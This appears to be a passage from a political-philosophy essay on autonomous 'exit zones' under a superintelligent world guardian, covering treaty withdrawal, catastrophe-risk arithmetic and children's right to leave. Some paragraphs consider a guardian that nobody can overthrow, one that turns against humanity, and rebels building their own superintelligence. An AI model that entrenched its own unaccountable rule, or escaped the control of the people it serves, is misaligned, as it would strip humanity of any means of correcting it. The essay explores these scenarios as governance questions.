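Distance protects Earth well against some dangers. Stone accepts that settling space would let humanity survive threats confined to one planet, such as a nuclear war, and thinks engineered pandemics would probably be a poor weapon in space. But he worries about dangers that could cross a galaxy, including self-replicating probes that hunt down civilisations and vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a bubble expanding at the speed of light destroys all the matter in its path.

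Stone uses the same arithmetic as for zones on Earth, with much larger numbers. If people settled a million star systems for a million years, each system would need a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in 100 trillion to keep the total risk under 1 per cent. He concludes that a catastrophe is effectively certain unless a system of government travels ahead of the settlers or with them. He lists six requirements for this system. It would have to be impossible to overthrow or avoid, know every route to such a catastrophe, observe all the relevant activities and be able to stop them. He says several of these requirements "basically describe God" and admits that the idea sounds authoritarian. He would ban interstellar travel until people have solved the problem.

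Two replies dispute how bad the outcome would be. One reply to Stone's post points out that probes moving apart at close to the speed of light may eventually be unable to affect one another. A disaster could then destroy most of what people had built, but it could not reach everyone. Another reply argues that a civilisation able to surround a star with energy collectors could survive almost anything, short of a discovery that overturns known physics. On that view, interstellar settlement carries only a small risk of disaster.

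Much of the disagreement is about physics that nobody understands yet. Stone guesses that there is an even chance that vacuum decay is possible, but the title of his post claims more than anyone can know. His case for waiting is stronger than his prediction, because nobody could call people back once they had settled many stars.

A guardian that took the danger seriously could send a copy of itself with the settlers, so they would not escape it by leaving. Stone suggests something similar, a network of superintelligences that act separately but coordinate. The guardian might even catch up with people who left earlier. A ship travelling at a twentieth of the speed of light needs 200 years to cover ten light years, so a ship ten times as fast could leave 180 years later and arrive at the same time. Stone imagines inviting the earlier settlers to join the system of government, but his requirement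 that nobody can avoid it suggests that they could not refuse. If the guardian sends no copy, the settlers are free, but everyone else must trust them and all their descendants.

### Leaving a ban

Many governments have decided whether a country may leave a treaty that bans dangerous weapons, though none has had to decide whether to let a star colony go. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives every member the right to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. A withdrawing member must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and state what those events are. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) explain that the drafters took the clause from the earlier test-ban treaty and added conditions to it. The country that wants to leave still decides for itself whether its reasons are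 sufficient.

North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT and gone through with it. It first gave notice in 1993, then suspended the withdrawal just before it took effect. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* reports that North Korea ordered the international inspectors out on 27 December 2002 and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving immediately. According to RFE/RL, it claimed that only one day of the earlier notice period remained.

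The American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* explains that North Korea's inspection agreement applied only while it belonged to the NPT, so a valid withdrawal would have ended inspections as well as the ban. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and UN sanctions did not make it give up its programme. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* warned that other countries might follow. None has yet, though Iran has threatened to. Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty* reports that a lawmaker submitted a bill to withdraw in March 2026, after the United States and Israel had begun striking Iran. In November the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg reported that parliament was ready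 to pass such a law urgently if the country's leaders decided to leave.

People drafting AI treaties have tried to learn from this. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let a country withdraw for the same kind of extraordinary events, with 12 months' notice. During that year, the country would have to remove its large clusters of AI chips from its territory or permanently disable them, and the other members would certify that it could no longer build dangerous AI. After it left, they could still use sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes if they had evidence that it was trying to build a superintelligence. *Article XV*, an earlier version of the clause from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same notice period and also requires certification.

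Under this draft, a country may leave the organisation but would still be bound by the ban. Residents of an exit zone would be in much the same position. MIRI acknowledges that the draft's conditions go beyond anything it could readily find in earlier treaties.

Finke's proposal is more permissive. His agreement would last five years, with a possible extension of two, and a country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. If no outside country could realistically build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Since no country would be outside a world-spanning guardian's authority, his reasoning suggests that its treaty should have no such clause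 either. But this reasoning is only about staying ahead of rivals. It leaves out people who want to live under a different authority, who need an exit most when the guardian governs everywhere.

The record of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that exit clauses don't reliably reveal who is dangerous. Finke reports that no member has ever withdrawn, yet Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted that his country had violated it. A country that wants forbidden weapons may find it easier to stay and cheat. A community that openly asks for a zone, however, has told the guardian where to look. If the guardian refuses every request, people who want to avoid its sensors may hide among everyone else. A world without zones would therefore not necessarily be free of the risk, though this isn't a reason to leave a zone unwatched.

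### Zones as insurance

Zones might also reduce catastrophic risk. Bostrom worries that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Zones could keep part of that civilisation from depending on the singleton.

Suppose the guardian has a yearly chance *q* of failing in a way that would kill everyone outside the zones, and at least one zone would survive with probability *s*. Suppose also that each of *n* zones has a yearly chance *p* of starting a catastrophe, and that any such catastrophe would kill everyone. Zones then remove a yearly extinction risk of *qs* and add one of *np*, so they make humanity safer when *qs* is larger than *np*. With 50 zones, a *p* of one in 100 million and an even chance that some zone survives, zones make humanity safer if the guardian's yearly chance of failure is above one in a million. If *p* is one in 100,000, the guardian's yearly chance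 of failure would have to be above one in a thousand.

A few zones would provide most of this insurance. If each zone had a 50 per cent chance of surviving the guardian's failure, independently of the others, five zones would give a 97 per cent chance that at least one survived. Fifty zones would raise that to almost 100 per cent, but would also multiply the risk of catastrophe by ten. People who want zones so that many ways of life can flourish therefore need an argument other than insurance to justify the extra forty-five.

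An exit zone's value as insurance also depends on how the guardian fails. If a faulty upgrade made the guardian stop working, the rest of the world might lose its power, food and medicine within weeks. A zone that ran its own farms and hospitals would have a good chance of surviving, and its people could teach skills that everyone else had forgotten. It could do this even with sensors in every laboratory, so the guardian would have to accept little extra risk. If the guardian turned against humanity, a zone on Earth would probably not last much longer than anywhere else, though a distant colony might last longer if no copy of the guardian had gone with it.

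Comparisons with exit zones could also reveal the guardian's mistakes before they became fatal. Suppose a medicine it gave to almost everyone slowly reduced fertility over three generations. The decline would be visible by comparison with a community that had refused the medicine and was still having children at the old rate. Again, the guardian could allow this and still watch for pathogens. Such comparisons are a poor test of the monitoring itself, because a good safety record proves so little.

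The remaining argument for leaving zones unwatched is that people there could organise a revolt if the guardian became a tyrant. Bostrom suggests that surveillance is one of the things that could make a singleton permanent, so an unwatched zone might be humanity's only chance to remove a bad one. But rebels would probably need their own superintelligence to defeat the guardian, and any zone private enough for them to build one would also let someone build one to use against everyone else. A tyrant would also have a strong reason to end that privacy before anyone could use it.

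## Third dispute: can people born in an exit zone leave it?

Suppose the guardian grants the 200,000 their zone, with sensors only in the laboratories. Thirty years later, a girl called Ruth is growing up there under a charter she had no vote on. Her grandparents, who had no vote on the guardian, complained that people long dead had decided how they would live, but they have made the same kind of decision for her.

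Ruth is better off than they were in one respect: she could move to the rest of the world, though she would then be under the guardian's full rule. But the zone's elders run its schools, courts and police. If they refuse to let her go, only the guardian is strong enough to force them to, so the children of people who moved there to escape its rule may need its help to leave.

### Is permission to leave enough?

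Political theorists have argued for decades about a smaller version of this problem, which is what a liberal state should do when a religious or cultural group treats some of its members badly. Most agree that members must be free to leave, but they disagree about how much that freedom achieves.

Chandran Kukathas, whose archipelago was one of the models for exit zones, relies on the right to leave the most. In a passage that Andrew Fagan quotes in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (2006), Kukathas calls it "the individual's only fundamental right", which people have whether or not their community recognises it. He thinks that as long as people can leave, the state should not judge or interfere with how a community lives. In his view, communities don't even have to teach their members to think for themselves.

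Kukathas accepts that upbringing shapes what people want but denies that this makes them less free. He thinks freedom depends on whether people can act on their preferences, not on how they came to have them. On his view, if Ruth has never heard of another way of life and has no wish to leave, nobody is holding her against her will.

This view has some merit. Everyone gets their first preferences from people they didn't choose, so a government that ignores the wishes of anyone with a narrow upbringing can overrule almost anybody. Minorities have often suffered when governments tried to free them from their own traditions.

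Susan Moller Okin gave the best-known reply in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She argued that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to, and that in many groups these are women and girls. A family may cut a daughter's schooling short, marry her off young and teach her that she must obey. Her brothers have less reason to leave and could do so more easily. Okin added that many women want fair treatment within their community, which a right to leave does not give them.

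Fagan's main example comes from Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindustani women in the Netherlands. Dutch law lets them divorce like anyone else. But Saharso found that they generally grew up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally, that their religion forbade divorce and remarriage, and that their parents would be disgraced if they came home. A woman who left a husband who beat her would lose most of the people she knew.

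Fagan distinguishes three obstacles to leaving. A community may forbid what a woman wants to do, threaten to banish her for doing it, or have shaped her so deeply that she would have to become a different person to leave. He thinks the usual right of exit addresses the first two obstacles but overlooks the third, so a woman who is legally free to leave still has to ask "exit into what?"

His evidence about identity is the weakest part of the argument. The prospect of losing home and family would keep many people from leaving whatever their sense of self, and one woman he quotes condemns the culture that taught her to suffer in silence. He also accepts that many people leave their communities and build good lives elsewhere. But his example still shows that people with the same legal right to leave can have very different chances of using it.

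Miriam Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, thinks theorists have wrongly reduced the options to state intervention and exit because they overlook how the state helps make women and girls vulnerable. A guardian could easily do the same. If it delivered a zone's medicine and money to the elders, every wife and child would depend on the elders for both. It could instead give each resident an account in her own name, which would weaken the elders' power without sending anyone into the zone.

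### What a person needs in order to go

Leslie Green's *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994) discusses minorities within minorities, such as dissenters in a small sect. Green doubted that being able to leave protects them well enough, because leaving a religion or culture, unlike changing banks, is painful and risky even if nobody prevents it.

Brian Barry tried to work out which losses the state should act against when someone leaves a group. Some are unavoidable, since a Catholic who leaves the Church loses its sacraments and no state can replace them. Others come from people using their own freedom, as when old friends stop calling. But a group may also impose losses it has no right to impose, for example by getting a former member sacked, and Barry thought the state should act against these.

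Property is a particular problem for people who leave communities that own everything in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), two Hutterites whose colony had expelled them sued for a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim and upheld the group's religious autonomy. Someone could therefore work on a colony's farm for decades and leave with almost nothing.

To have a real chance of leaving, Ruth needs to know that other ways of life exist. She also needs enough education to manage in one of them, some money, and a place that will take her. The guardian could supply the money and the place without entering the zone, perhaps by keeping a flat and a year's income ready for anyone who reaches the border. Knowledge and education are harder to provide, because she needs them while she is a child in the care of people who may not want her to have them.

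### One or two more years of school

The US Supreme Court ruled on a dispute over Amish children's education in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*. Three Amish families withdrew Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller, both 15, and Vernon Yutzy, 14, after they finished eighth grade in public school. A county court fined each father $5. The fathers argued that high school would threaten a way of life based on the biblical instruction not to conform to this world.

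The Supreme Court ruled six to one for the parents. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the state had a strong interest in compulsory education, but denied that this interest overrides all others. According to the Berkley Center's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the Court found that the parents' informal vocational training was an adequate alternative to high school, and that Wisconsin had not shown how an exemption would damage its interest in universal education.

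Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, objecting that the other justices had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. A child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and would have to break with Amish tradition to become one. Frieda had testified that she herself opposed going to high school for religious reasons, so Douglas agreed with the ruling on her father. Barbara and Vernon had not given their views, so he dissented from the rulings on their fathers.

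Morgan's (1986) *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)* reports Justice Potter Stewart's reply that nothing in the record suggested the children's beliefs differed from their parents'. That reply is weak because two of the three children had never had to say what they believed. Douglas was right to want their answers, though answers alone might not reveal much. Frieda testified at 15 in a case against her own father. A child in a zone that allowed no contact with outsiders would know even less about what she was turning down.

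Morgan adds Justice Byron White's point that many Amish children left the faith when they came of age and had to make their way in the wider world. That gives the state a reason to care about their education. It is also some evidence that leaving school after eighth grade had not trapped them.

*Yoder* therefore gives a closed zone less support than its founders might hope. Frieda could read and write, had been to a public school and lived in a country where most people weren't Amish. Her parents wanted her exempted from about a year of high school. A zone that taught its children nothing about life outside it would need a much larger exemption.

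In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Yoder* beyond school attendance. It ruled for parents who wanted to take their young children out of lessons with storybooks that conflicted with their religious beliefs. That December, the Court told a federal appeals court to reconsider whether New York could fine three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated pupils.

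In *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), the Second Circuit again ruled against the schools. It reasoned that a vaccine requirement does not teach children anything or make them affirm a belief, so it does not interfere with their religious development as the policies in *Yoder* and *Mahmoud* did. The court also rejected the argument that the Amish live too far from other people to spread much disease, because measles and whooping cough had already reached some Amish communities. Relying on isolation would be unwise for an exit zone too. WKBW's *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case* reports that the plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to take the case again.

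The New York law mainly protects people from catching diseases from one another. If parents in a zone refuse something that affects only their own child, the guardian needs another reason to overrule them.

### What Ruth could undo at 18

The Amish plaintiffs in *Miller* argued that vaccination is a greater burden than unwanted lessons, because parents can counter a lesson at home but can't reverse an injection. The Second Circuit answered that a heavier burden is not necessarily the same kind of burden. That may be the right way to apply *Yoder*, but whether a decision can be reversed matters a great deal to the child. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning adults should not close off important choices before a child is old enough to make them.

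| What the zone decides for a child | Can she undo it as an adult? | What could make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons about the wider world | Mostly, with time and help | Never learning to read, or losing too many years of study |
| No contact with people elsewhere | Mostly | Marrying and having children before she meets any |
| No vaccine | Usually, by having it later | Catching the disease first |
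| No treatment for a serious illness | Often not | Disability or death |
| No enhancement that works only in early childhood | No | Passing the age limit |

The zone's rules on marriage may affect Ruth's chances of leaving more than its rules on schooling. If she has a baby at 16 and her husband's family would keep the child if she left, she may never leave, however much she learns later. A minimum age for marriage would protect her without changing anything she learns at school.

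Treatment that saves a child's sight is a fairly easy case, because hardly anyone would later wish they had gone without it. Enhancement is a harder case. Suppose almost every child elsewhere has a treatment before the age of five that greatly improves memory and reasoning, but the zone refuses it. Ruth can't have it at 18. But a child who has had the treatment can't undo it, and might grow up to find life in the zone unbearably slow. Both decisions are irreversible, so we can't use a rule against irreversible decisions to choose between them.

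It may be more useful to ask whether an adult with the treatment or one without it could live well in more places. If people with the treatment can be happy in the zone, but people without it can't find work or friends anywhere else, that is a reason to require the treatment. But much of that disadvantage depends on how everyone else lives. The guardian could help maintain towns elsewhere where people manage without enhancement, so that Ruth would have somewhere to go without being enhanced. That would be much less intrusive than altering every child in the zone against the parents' wishes.

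### Whether the guardian should come in

To guarantee that every child can leave, the guardian would have to know what she learns, whether she sees a doctor, and what her parents do when she talks about going. It would need to be in the schools and sometimes in the homes, so founders who left to escape its laws would still have it supervising their families. It would not be a neutral supervisor, because it governs the place the children might move to. If it wrote the lessons about the wider world, it might make that world sound so attractive that the zone emptied within a generation.

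If the guardian stays out, the founders can bring up children who don't know that they could live anywhere else. Those children could be less free than the 200,000 founders, who at least knew enough to ask for a zone. Also, if the founders say their ancestors' vote did not bind them, they can't consistently say their own charter binds their grandchildren.

Defenders of exit zones can fairly reply that every child grows up in somebody's way of life, including the billions who attend the guardian's schools. If children in the zones must learn about the wider world, children elsewhere should learn about the zones, preferably from people who live in them.

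Robert Nozick saw this problem in his own framework and thought that children must learn about the alternatives, but he left open how. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* compares two methods. The central authority could require every community to teach reading, arithmetic and something about other ways of life. Or it could leave schooling unregulated and let adults who had received too little education sue their parents or the community's leaders.

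The post favors lawsuits because a court would act only when someone claimed actual harm, and it could consider the family's circumstances. The post also predicts that few communities would neglect education badly, because they would need marketable skills to trade for things like medical care, and trade would bring news of how other people live.

Lawsuits would keep the guardian out of the classroom, but a woman who can't read and doesn't know that courts exist is unlikely to sue, and money could not give her back her childhood if she won. The argument from trade is also weaker under a guardian. If the guardian provides free medicine and machines do most of the work, a community may need nothing from its neighbours and have little reason to teach its children skills that other people would pay for.

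### What each safeguard would cost the zone

A right of return would disrupt the zone least. At 18, anyone born there could move to the wider world as a full member, with housing, money and any schooling she had missed. She should also be free to return to the zone later, so that she doesn't have to choose permanently between a life she knows and one she has never seen. The zone would lose some of its young people and could not make them repay the cost of their upbringing, but it would keep its schools, faith and privacy. But the right would be little use to someone who has never heard of it or who would have to leave her children behind.

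The zone could require everyone to live across the border for a year at 18, which would give them a better basis for choosing where to settle. Amish practice is a distant precedent, since the Amish baptise people only when they are old enough to choose, and many teenagers have more freedom beforehand. A compulsory year would be hard on a community that wants little contact with outsiders, because eventually almost every adult would have lived elsewhere. It would also coerce anyone who didn't want to go. A lonely year among strangers might put people off a life outside that they would have enjoyed after five years, so it would help if they could stay with former residents of the zone.

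Independent visitors could reach children earlier. The zone and the wider world might jointly appoint a panel, including people from other zones, to speak to every child alone once a year. The zone would lose its seclusion but keep its laws, and the guardian would intervene only if the elders tried to stop a child from leaving. To protect the zone's independence, the visitors should check only that the child is learning to read, has medical care, is not facing a forced marriage and knows she may leave at 18. If they also judged the school's history lessons, they would be helping to govern the zone. Some children will also tell the visitors whatever their parents want them to say.

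The zone could also renew its charter each generation, for instance with a secret vote every 25 years on whether to keep it, change it or rejoin the wider world. Like the proposed renewal votes on the guardian itself, this would give people born later a say, but here too departures could distort the result. Suppose 60 of every 100 young adults dislike the charter, and 40 of those 60 have already left. Those who remain would support the charter by 40 votes to 20, although most of their generation dislikes it. That result is reasonable if those who left wanted a different life anyway, but some of them might have stayed if an earlier vote had improved the charter.

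Requiring a vote to renew the charter would mean the zone was no longer permanent. A sect that believes its law comes from God may refuse to put it to a vote. If the charter lost the vote, people who still wanted to live by it could lose their place to do so, unless the zone let them keep part of its territory.

The right of return and the visitors' few questions are the hardest safeguards for the founders to refuse, because they leave nearly all of the zone's way of life intact. A zone that could not survive them would depend on its children's ignorance or inability to leave. The compulsory year and the renewal vote place a much heavier burden on a community, so it seems reasonable to let zones choose whether to adopt them.

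With such safeguards, a zone could have a kind of consent that the guardian can't. If Ruth spends a year across the border, with money and a home available to her there, and then returns to the zone, she has consented to its laws about as clearly as people ever consent to a government.
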